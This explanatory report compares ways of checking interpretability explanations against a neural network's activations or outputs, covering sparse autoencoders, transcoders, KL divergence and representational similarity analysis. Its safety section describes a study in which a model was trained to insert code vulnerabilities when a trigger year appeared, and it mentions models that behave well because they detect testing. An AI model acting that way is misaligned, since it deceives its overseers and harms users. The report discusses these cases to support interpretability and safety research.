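# Representational and Behavioral Fidelity: Should an Explanation of a Neural Network Match Its Activations or Its Outputs?

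## What does it mean for an explanation to match a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeated small corrections. Developers choose the procedure but not the resulting function, and reading the weights one by one tells them very little about it. Interpretability is the study of what such a function does and how it does it. An explanation might be a list of the concepts a network represents, a diagram of the parts that carry out some task, a simpler program with the same outputs, or an English sentence about one internal state. Two common ways to check whether an explanation is right are to compare it with the network's internal states and to compare it with the network's outputs, and the two can give different results.

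### Layers, activations and outputs

Most of this work concerns transformer language models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Such a model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers, then changes those vectors layer by layer. An activation is the vector the network holds at a given layer while processing a given input.

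Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the layers as working on a shared running vector, the residual stream, with one such vector for each position in the text. A layer doesn't overwrite the stream. It computes something from the stream's current contents and adds the result back in. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the update in two steps, which with h for the stream come to:

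h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into the output distribution, a set of probabilities that sum to 1.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its individual coordinates aren't special because, as Elhage and colleagues observed, rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A sensible measure of distance between activations should therefore give the same result whichever axes are chosen, as the squared distance used below does.

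### Explanations that run

It is easy to come up with a plausible explanation of a network. To test one, researchers turn it into a stand-in that can compute, then compare the stand-in with the original network.

The most familiar case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, called a "feature", is meant to stand for one thing the network represents. To test the approximation, researchers substitute it for the real activation, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the predictions get. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this test for dictionaries in general. A transcoder imitates a layer's computation by predicting the layer's output from its input, and a network with transcoders in place of some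 of its layers is called a replacement model. Even an English sentence can be tested this way if a second model reconstructs the activation from it.

The drawback is that the explanation directly describes the stand-in, not the network. Someone who reports that a feature fires for the Golden Gate Bridge is describing a part of the stand-in. As Ladner and Althoff stress, the report holds for the network only so far as the stand-in matches it.

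### Matching the activations

Representational fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's activations. Write x₁ to x_N for the activations on N inputs, x̂ᵢ for the explanation's version of xᵢ, and x̄ for the mean activation. Then

mean squared error = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

explained variance = 1 − Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector.

If three activations are (4, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2), and an explanation rebuilds them as (3, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 1), the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1. These sum to 2, so the mean squared error is 2/3. Whether that is good depends on how spread out the activations are. Their mean is (2, 2), and their squared distances from it are 5, 1 and 4, which sum to 10, so the explained variance is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Multiplying all the activations and their reconstructions by ten would multiply the mean squared error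 by 100 but leave the explained variance at 0.8.

A perfect score is 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and a negative score is worse than guessing the mean. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of the MLPs in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Without further training, the result scored below 0.

Papers divide reconstruction error by different denominators, so their scores may not be directly comparable. *SharedSAE* (2026), a paper on using one dictionary for several language models, uses the formula above for evaluation, but in training it divides each squared error by the squared length of the activation itself. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar normalized error. In the example, this gives an average error of 0.10, while explained variance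 leaves 0.20 unexplained. The normalized error is lower for the same reconstruction because it also gives credit for getting the mean right.

### Matching the outputs

Behavioral fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's outputs. Let p be the network's output distribution at some position in a text, and q the distribution once the stand-in is in place. The KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) ), summed over all tokens t.

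The KL divergence, measured in nats, is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "fish", and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the stand-in, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.236, −0.139 and 0, so the divergence is about 0.097 nats.

Loss increase brings in the actual text. A language model's loss at a position is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If that was "cat", the loss goes from 0.357 to 0.693, an increase of 0.336. If it was "dog", the loss *falls* by 0.693, because here the stand-in predicts better than the network did. That would be welcome in a replacement for the network. In an explanation of it, it's an error. KL divergence always counts such a difference against the stand-in, while an average loss can hide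 it among the increases. (When the text follows the network's own probabilities the two measures agree on average: 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.2 × 0.693 is again 0.097.)

Many papers rescale the loss increase into a percentage, "loss recovered". *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it against the loss when the activation is set to zero, which works out to

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_stand-in) / (L_zero − L_original).

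If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the stand-in and 8.0 with the activations zeroed, the stand-in recovers 96% of the loss. *SharedSAE* uses the mean activation as its baseline instead of zero. If the mean baseline gave a loss of 5.0, the same stand-in would recover 90%. The loss increase of 0.2 nats doesn't depend on the baseline, so it is probably the safer number to quote.

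Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the network and the stand-in give the highest probability to the same token. In the example, both rank "cat" first, so they agree. At a second position, the network might give three tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, while the stand-in gives them 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The two rank different tokens first there, so agreement over both positions is 50%. Yet the KL divergence at the second position is only 0.007 nats, about one-fourteenth of its value at the first.

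Agreement rates also depend heavily on which tokens are counted. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that their largest replacement model for an 18-layer transformer matched the original's top token on 50% of prompts, counting only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Hu and colleagues counted ordinary tokens when they compared a model trained for long reasoning with its base model. Even with no stand-in attached, the base model agreed with the reasoning model on about 61% of tokens, because many tokens are easy to guess. A rate of 50% on hard tokens may therefore be a better result than 61% on ordinary ones.

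An explanation that closely matches a network's outputs may not closely match its activations, and vice versa. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction to their pruned neurons, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the activation error remained substantially higher.

### Matching the steps

Mechanistic faithfulness, the third standard, requires an explanation to reach its result by the same intermediate steps as the network. An explanation can match the network's outputs, and even many of its activations, without doing this. Olah (2025) introduces the idea in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* using sorting algorithms, many of which return the same list by different steps.

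Insertion sort and selection sort, for example, always produce the same final results, so comparing those results can't tell them apart, but comparing their working memory can. Insertion sort goes through a list from the left and puts each new number in its place among those already handled. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it to the front of the unsorted part. Both turn (2, 3, 1) into (1, 2, 3). After one pass, though, insertion sort still holds (2, 3, 1), because 3 was already in place after 2, while selection sort holds (1, 3, 2).

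Comparing memory can also fail to distinguish different algorithms. Given (3, 1, 2), insertion sort and selection sort both hold (1, 3, 2) after one pass and (1, 2, 3) after two. Changing the memory between passes reveals the difference. If we change the 1 to a 9 after the first pass, both hold (9, 3, 2). Insertion sort then treats the 9 and 3 as already sorted, inserts the 2 before them, and returns (2, 9, 3). Selection sort doesn't revisit the first position, so it returns (9, 2, 3).

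Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness by pushing the activations of the original network and its stand-in in the same direction and checking whether the effects match. Mechanistic faithfulness has no single formula comparable to explained variance or KL divergence.

Olah argues that forcing two sorting algorithms to agree on their memory after every computational step would probably force them to be the same. This gives some reason to trust transcoders, which have to match the network one layer at a time, but he also constructs a toy case in which a transcoder still learns a different mechanism from the network's. He is less concerned about SAEs, because an SAE only provides a vocabulary for describing what an activation contains, not an account of how the network computed it. Sharkey and colleagues consider this a limitation, since the field's goal is to understand the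 mechanisms.

### The word "faithfulness"

Authors use "faithfulness" for all three standards. Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in faithful if its activations stay within a small distance of the network's, which is representational fidelity. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a paper on SAEs, measures faithfulness by loss recovered, which is behavioral. Hu and colleagues report both an "output faithfulness" and an "internal faithfulness." *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls a reconstruction "mechanistically faithful" if it exactly replicates each MLP's computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls a text description faithful only if it is true of the activation's causal role, regardless of how well the activation can be reconstructed from it.

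The inconsistent terminology matters because criteria for faithfulness can disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied explanations that mark which parts of an input mattered to a decision. They proved that any two of three established criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also note that "fidelity" and "completeness" are used as synonyms. To avoid confusion, this report uses "representational fidelity" for a match to activations, "behavioral fidelity" for a match to outputs, and "mechanistic faithfulness" for a match to the steps of the computation. It uses "faithfulness" alone only in quotations or as the name of a particular score.

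### Two lineages

Behavioral fidelity comes from rule extraction, a 1990s research program that tried to turn trained networks into readable if-then rules. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley recounts that Andrews and colleagues proposed criteria for such rules in 1995, including fidelity (agreement with the network) and accuracy (agreement with the right answers). In 2004 Zhou pointed out that these two criteria conflict wherever the network is wrong. Bewley agrees, and argues that a copy that outperforms the network is a bad result for someone who plans to keep using the network, because it obscures the network's limitations. The "dog" case above is a small example of this.

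Neuroscientists have long compared internal states. Representational similarity analysis, introduced in 2008, compares how two systems represent the relationships among the same stimuli, and encoding models predict brain responses from a network's activations. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle show in *Representation with a capital 'R'* that two encoding models with similarly good predictions may rely on units with different roles in recognition. They fitted both models to a face-selective area of the human brain, using the same layer of an image network, and the two predicted new responses about equally well. For each model, they then silenced the 1% of units it weighted most heavily. The two resulting sets of recognition losses correlated at only 0.149 across 1,000 image categories.

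### Why the choice matters for safety

Behavioral fidelity alone could be enough for predicting a model's answers to ordinary questions. But safety researchers also have to consider models whose outputs look fine while their internal computation does not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical input-output behavior may use very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

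In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. A stand-in built and scored only on 2023 prompts could reach a KL divergence of zero without containing any trace of the behavior. Follow-up work found that a simple classifier reading the model's activations could detect the trigger almost perfectly. This supports examining activations, but only to a degree, because the classifier needs activations from prompts that contain the trigger. A stand-in that perfectly matched the activations on 2023 prompts might also have missed the behavior.

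The argument for matching activations is stronger when a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, another possibility that Barez and colleagues discuss. The detection happens on the same input the tester is using, and the output may not reveal it.

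## Can networks agree in their outputs and differ inside, or the reverse?

Both can happen, and a network small enough to work by hand shows how. A two-layer linear network multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂, the readout, to get the output:

y = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden state from h to Qh. The output becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x, so the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input.

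Suppose an input produces the hidden state (1, 2) and the readout weights are (1, 1), so the output is 3. Let Q multiply the first hidden number by 10 and the second by 0.1. The hidden state becomes (10, 0.2), the readout weights become (0.1, 10), and the output is 0.1 × 10 + 10 × 0.2, which is still 3. But (10, 0.2) is a very poor reconstruction of (1, 2), since its squared error is 84.24 and the squared length of the original is 5.

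Q can change the relations among activations as well as their values, so comparing relations instead can still make the two networks look different. For example, suppose two more inputs have hidden states (2, 2) and (1, 4). The first is at a distance of 1 from (1, 2), and the second is at a distance of 2. Q changes the three states to (10, 0.2), (20, 0.2) and (10, 0.4), so the distances become 10 and 0.2, and the second input is now the nearest neighbor. Both networks still output 3, 4 and 5 for the three inputs. Q is guaranteed to preserve distances only if it is a rotation or a reflection.

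Networks can also agree inside and differ in their outputs, which is simpler to show. If a second network has the same hidden state (1, 2) and a readout of (1, −1), its hidden activations match the first network's perfectly, but it outputs −1 instead of 3.

How much of this applies to an explanation depends on how researchers use it. A surrogate trained separately to copy a network has its own later layers, so it can match the network's outputs but not its activations, or the reverse. An SAE's reconstruction is fed into the network's own later layers, so an exact reconstruction gives exact outputs. Q's activations, (10, 0.2), would not work as a reconstruction, because the original readout (1, 1) would turn them into 10.2. Different reconstructions can still produce the same output, since that readout gives 3 for (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0).

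### Which hidden states does a task allow?

If every network could have arbitrary activations, comparing them would be pointless. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked when the task does determine them. They derived the full set of weights with which a two-layer linear network reaches the lowest possible squared error on its training data, and picked out narrower classes within it. For each class they examined the similarity matrix, which holds the dot product of the hidden states for every pair of inputs. (In the table, "smallest" refers to the sum of squares.)

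| Class of solution | Condition beyond fitting the training data | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Smallest combined map W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Smallest hidden states and readout weights | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Smallest weights in both layers | Fixed by the training data |

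Hidden states can be nearly arbitrary. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution whose hidden states form an elephant when plotted. In the last two classes, the hidden states can still rotate or reflect, but their similarities can't change. Each of these classes has a fixed similarity matrix, and the two matrices generally differ, so two networks that compute the same function may not match exactly, even if both have well-constrained representations.

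Robustness to input noise does not push a network into the constrained classes. Such noise passes through both layers, so the damage depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q does not change. The network with the smallest product is the most robust, but its hidden states are still nearly arbitrary. Low error on new data doesn't constrain them either, for much the same reason.

Noise in the weights, by contrast, harms the rescaled network much more than the original, even though both compute the same function. Random changes to the readout do damage in proportion to the squared length of the hidden state, and random changes to the first layer do damage in proportion to the squared length of the readout. In the example, these squared lengths are 5 and 2 in the original network, a total of 7, and 100.04 and 100.01 in the rescaled network, a total of about 200.

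If the two kinds of weight noise count equally, the lowest possible total for an output of 3 is 6. To see this, write w for the readout and note that

‖h − w‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖w‖² − 2 × 3.

The left side can't be negative, so the total is at least 6, and it equals 6 only when h and w are the same vector, with a squared length of 3. That vector can point in any direction. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the expected error under noise in the weights.

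They also tried nonlinear networks, for which no one has a complete description of the solutions. Starting from a trained digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons, they reshaped its hidden activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same across the whole training set. The outputs can change without changing the predicted digit, but changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as adding neurons with no outgoing connections, were also enough to produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task. Networks with rescaled, duplicated or superfluous neurons lost accuracy faster than the original when noise was added to their weights, though duplication did less harm because the noise partly averaged out.

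Defenders of representational comparison therefore have a decent reply to the Q argument. Training may rarely produce networks with scrambled representations, even though such networks exist. Many training methods favor small weights, directly or as a side effect, and Braun and colleagues suggest that this preference could explain why separately trained networks, and perhaps brains, develop similar representations. If so, a large mismatch in similarity patterns is evidence that two systems compute differently.

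Still, they describe this as a bias of particular training methods, so anyone comparing two systems would have to justify relying on it in each case. It preserves the pattern of similarities but not the role of any single neuron. It probably doesn't extend to a stand-in trained under a constraint, such as sparsity, that the network itself was trained without.

The defender has some empirical support as well. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models by both their activations and their classification behavior. The activation measures that tracked behavior best were Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation and overall rescaling, and linear centered kernel alignment, a normalized comparison of similarity matrices. Linear predictivity, which measures how well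 a regression can predict one model's activations from another's, did only moderately well. Braun and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations, where its score depended more on the class of solution than on whether two networks computed the same function. Bo and colleagues included untrained models in their comparison, so some of the agreement they found may come from the easy distinction between trained and untrained models.

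### When outputs almost match

The Q argument concerns networks with identical outputs, but a real stand-in's outputs only approximate the original network's. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known theorem about the identical case. If two language models give the same probabilities on every input, their last hidden states, from which the token scores are computed, can differ only by an invertible linear map Q. The theorem assumes that the hidden states and the token vectors use all the available dimensions.

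Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have nearly identical output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, without a linear map even approximately relating their hidden states. They constructed pairs of models, kept the hidden states fixed, and lengthened the token vectors. The KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two sets of hidden states, never rose above 0.001.

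Two models can be close in KL divergence and still differ inside if they disagree about unlikely tokens. Suppose one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and a second model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.002 nats. But the first model rates the second token nine times as likely as the third, and the second model reverses that ratio, so their hidden states must relate to those tokens quite differently. KL divergence gives almost no weight to that difference because neither token is likely to appear.

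Comparing outputs more strictly closes much of this gap. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) used the squared distance between the models' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. They proved that if this distance is small enough, the last hidden states must be close to linearly related. They also trained small "student" networks to copy a "teacher" on an artificial classification task. The teacher and all the students reached 99.9% accuracy, but students trained on KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation with the teacher of 0.580, compared with 0.999 for those trained on logits.

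Behavioral fidelity therefore provides more information about a network's internals when it is measured over the whole output distribution, including unlikely tokens. Top-1 agreement would provide less than KL divergence because it ignores every token except the most likely one. However, these guarantees apply only to the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending them to earlier layers as an open problem, and most of what interpretability researchers want to explain happens in those layers.

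### From activation error to output error

For a stand-in placed inside the original network, there is a direct formula for how much output error a given activation error causes. Suppose the stand-in's activation is off by a small vector e. The logits then change by approximately δ = Je, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If p is the original output distribution and q the new one, the definition of softmax gives

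KL(p‖q) = ln( Σ p(t) exp(δ(t)) ) − Σ p(t) δ(t).

Expanding the exponential and the logarithm for small δ, the terms of first order cancel. What is left is half the variance of δ across tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

KL ≈ ½ ( Σ p(t) δ(t)² − (Σ p(t) δ(t))² ) = ½ δᵀFδ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

F is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution. Putting Je in place of δ gives

KL ≈ ½ eᵀJᵀFJe.

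*Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025), a paper on language models with sparse activations, derives the same expansion in the logits. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) uses the corresponding expansion for small errors in a network's weights.

The variance form makes sense because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is also reasonably accurate for errors that aren't tiny. In the earlier example with "cat", "dog" and "fish", the formula gives 0.083 nats, and the exact divergence is 0.097. In a transformer, an error at one position can also affect the predictions at later positions, so the total divergence is a sum of such terms.

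Squared error, eᵀe, weights every direction equally, while the output error weights directions by JᵀFJ. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) treats this matrix as a measure of distance between activations. Two activations can be close in ordinary distance and far apart in this one, or the reverse. If Je = 0, the error has no effect on the output to this order, but training an SAE on squared error still penalizes it in full.

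If λ is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀFJ, the formula also implies that the output error is at most about ½λ‖e‖², so shrinking the activation error toward zero shrinks the output error as well. Shrinking the output error doesn't guarantee anything about the part of e that lies in directions with little or no effect on the output. Matching activations is therefore the stricter standard for a stand-in of this kind when both errors are close to zero. Most reconstructions have larger errors, and the two standards can then rank explanations in opposite orders.

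Take an activation with two uncorrelated coordinates, a with variance 100 and b with variance 1, both with mean zero, and let the rest of the network compute

y = 0.01a + 5b.

The variance of y is 0.01² × 100 + 5² × 1 = 0.01 + 25 = 25.01. An explanation that keeps a and drops b explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance of the activations, but loses 25/25.01, or 99.96%, of the variance of the output. An explanation that keeps b and drops a explains only about 1% of the variance of the activations, but reproduces the output almost perfectly.

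To put this in nats, let y be the difference between the logits of two tokens that start out equally likely. The formula then reduces to one-eighth of the squared change in y. An error of 0.1 in a changes y by 0.001, which gives about 0.0000001 nats. An error of 0.1 in b changes y by 0.5, which gives about 0.03 nats. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases, so the choice of training loss for a dictionary matters.

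Trained networks may be less lopsided than this, but researchers have found the same tendency in them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) examined networks trained to compute several features of their input and found that some features took up much more of the variance in the activations than others. The paper warns that autoencoders trained on squared error will favor the high-variance features and may neglect others that play an important role in the computation. *Representation biases* (2025) describes models trained on both easy and harder tasks whose representations look very similar to those of models trained on the easy task alone. The easy features do play a causal role in behavior, so an explanation is right to include them, but a high explained variance doesn't show that nothing important is missing.

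### Similar patterns from different features

Explained variance requires activations that correspond coordinate by coordinate. Neuroscientists comparing a brain with an artificial network usually can't get this correspondence, because the two have different numbers of units and no obvious pairing between them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require it. A researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems and, for each system, makes a table of how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables.

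The score depends on how the researcher measures dissimilarity. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that different measures pick out different mechanisms, with no agreed way to decide which of them matters for recognizing objects. For example, the responses (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are perfectly correlated, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall strength of a response, but their Euclidean distance is about 3.7.

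A more serious problem is that, whichever measure one picks, two systems can respond to different features of the stimuli and still produce the same table. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine one system that responds only to how shiny objects are and another that responds only to their shape. If objects alike in shininess also happen to be alike in shape, the two systems' RSA score will be high.

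They then built a real case with VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network normally and measured how far apart it placed the ten classes in its last convolutional layer. Next they chose ten pixel positions, one per class, so that the distances between the positions correlated at over 0.90 with those between the classes. They marked every photograph with a single pixel at its class's position and trained more networks on the marked photographs.

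These networks learned to classify photographs by the pixel alone. They classified marked photographs perfectly, but their accuracy on unmarked ones was near chance, which is 10% for ten classes. The normal network did not use the pixel at all, yet its RSA score with these networks on marked photographs was close to the score between two normally trained networks.

Dujmović and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the two kinds of network had similar representations and differed only in the final classifying step. They trained other networks with pixel positions that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances. Those networks classified marked photographs just as well, but their RSA scores were much lower, so the high score came from the layout of the pixels.

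Natural datasets may not have confounds arranged so conveniently, so the researchers placed pixels by hand according to ordinary categories. Pixels for animate things were near one another, and those for faces were nearer to each other than to those for bodies. They then compared the resulting networks with recordings from human visual cortex. The supplement to an earlier version of their paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference between these networks' scores and those of networks trained on natural images (p = 0.647). This doesn't prove that the scores are equal, but a one-pixel classifier shouldn't score close to a normal network if RSA measures shared mechanism.

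None of this shows that confounds produced the high scores in published comparisons of networks and brains, as Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. In a later version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they argued that the datasets in use probably contain such confounds. They recommend testing on stimuli designed to separate the confounded features. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, removing the pixel was enough to lower the RSA scores, along with the accuracy of every network that had relied on it.

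## Should a sparse dictionary be trained to reproduce activations or outputs?

Squared error on activations and error on outputs weight the directions of an activation differently, so the training loss determines what a dictionary leaves out. Researchers usually train on squared error, which takes much less compute. A dictionary trained only on outputs may also reproduce them through computations the network doesn't use.

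### How a sparse autoencoder works

Language models seem to represent more things than their activations have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. An SAE therefore has many more dictionary directions than dimensions, and uses only a few of them for any one activation. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each dictionary direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

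x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ + c

In a dictionary with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) equals both 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃. Both reconstructions have zero squared error, but a sparsity penalty favors 5d₃ because it uses one feature instead of two.

Early SAEs enforced sparsity with an L1 penalty, a constant φ times the sum of the feature strengths. Here the sums are 7 and 5, so the penalty also favors 5d₃. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that the penalty rewards smaller strengths even when the right features are already active, a side effect known as shrinkage. If d₃ has strength z, the loss is (5 − z)² + φz, which is lowest at z = 5 − φ/2. With φ = 1, the strength is 4.5 instead of 5.

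A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. If the encoder's weights are the dictionary directions themselves and its biases are zero, the three strengths before selection are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is exact. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

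### Three losses

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Dan Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed training the dictionary to reproduce the network's outputs. (A different Braun worked with Grant and Saxe on linear networks.) Tamkin and colleagues had trained a similar "codebook" end to end in 2023, but they had to retrain the network along with it, while Braun and colleagues left the network frozen.

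One objection to squared error is that it may teach an SAE more about the dataset than about the network. Larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. A large enough dictionary could have one entry for every data point, which would reconstruct the activations very well but explain nothing about the network. A dictionary of limited size may fill up with distinctions that the network's later layers ignore.

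They compared three losses. In these losses, y is the network's output distribution, ŷ is the output distribution with the SAE in place, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, ℓ is the SAE's layer and L is the number of layers.

Local: ‖x − x̂‖² + φ‖z‖₁

KL-only: KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

KL-plus-downstream: KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁ + (β / (L − ℓ)) Σ ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖², summed over the later layers k

In the last formula, xₖ is the original activation at layer k, and x̂ₖ is the activation there after the SAE's reconstruction has passed through the layers in between. Neither of the last two losses compares x̂ with x at the SAE's own layer, so the SAE may output anything there as long as the later values that the loss compares match the originals.

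Braun and colleagues trained SAEs of all three kinds on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model with 768-dimensional activations. Each dictionary began with 46,080 directions. For a close comparison at layer 6, they picked three SAEs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts, about 0.12 to 0.15 nats above the original 3.139.

| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Loss increase (nats) | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
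|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| KL-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| KL-plus-downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

(The lengths leave out the first token of each text, where activations are unusually large.)

The local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the KL-only SAE for the same loss increase. With roughly 40 active features each, the local SAE increased loss by 0.228, the KL-only SAE by 0.099 and the KL-plus-downstream SAE by 0.124. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results. Training an end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training a local one, but neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much data noticeably helped the local SAEs, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gap.

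The KL-plus-downstream SAE seems to need fewer features partly because it splits them less. The local SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases like "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the KL-plus-downstream SAE had features for "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. Its features were also no harder to interpret. When one language model described each feature and a second used the description to predict when the feature would be active, the two SAEs scored about the same at a similar number of active features.

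### Other paths through the network

The KL-only SAE matched the outputs about as well as the local SAE, but the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals. The layers after the SAE were unchanged and still produced nearly the usual predictions from these unfamiliar activations. Braun and colleagues suggest that a feature might exploit a transformation in a later layer that the network normally doesn't use, or uses for another purpose. The explanation would then have good behavioral fidelity but poor mechanistic faithfulness.

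Some of the mismatch is a difference in scale, which is less worrying. GPT-2 rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so a KL-only SAE can cut its L1 penalty by shrinking its output, and the next layer will largely undo the shrinkage. That is probably why its reconstructions were only 0.31 times the length of the originals. The shrinkage still affects later layers, because a layer that adds its usual contribution to a stream a third of its normal length changes the stream about three times as much, relative to what was already there. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the explained variance improved greatly, but the KL-only SAE was still the worst.

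A second piece of evidence is that two KL-only SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different features, whereas two local SAEs learned similar features, as did two KL-plus-downstream SAEs. This suggests that many sets of features can produce the right outputs with so few active at a time, much as the readout (1, 1) gave 3 for (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). At most one of the two KL-only dictionaries can list the features the network really uses, and the large errors at later layers make it doubtful that either does.

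Matching activations doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie along a single line, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them perfectly. For example, the activation (1, 0) is the sum of the unit vectors (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866). It is also 0.707 times the sum of (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), and any other pair placed symmetrically about the line would also work. An L1 penalty would be lowest for a direction along the line itself, because wider pairs need larger strengths. TopK allows all these solutions equally if k is at least 2. So squared error alone doesn't ensure the agreement between seeds on GPT-2, which is an empirical finding about those SAEs, trained with an L1 penalty.

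Adding the downstream term brought the KL-plus-downstream SAE's errors at later layers extremely close to the local SAE's, and it still needed only about half as many active features. Its features also resembled the local SAE's more than the KL-only features did, though a distinct group pointed in very different directions from the local ones.

### A direction the network barely uses

An appendix to the same paper contains the clearest case of one objective keeping information that the other drops. Braun and colleagues plotted the features of a local SAE and a KL-plus-downstream SAE at layer 10, placing similar features close together. One region contained 593 local features and only 2 KL-plus-downstream features. The features there had no obvious theme, but they all pointed away from the direction along which the activations vary most.

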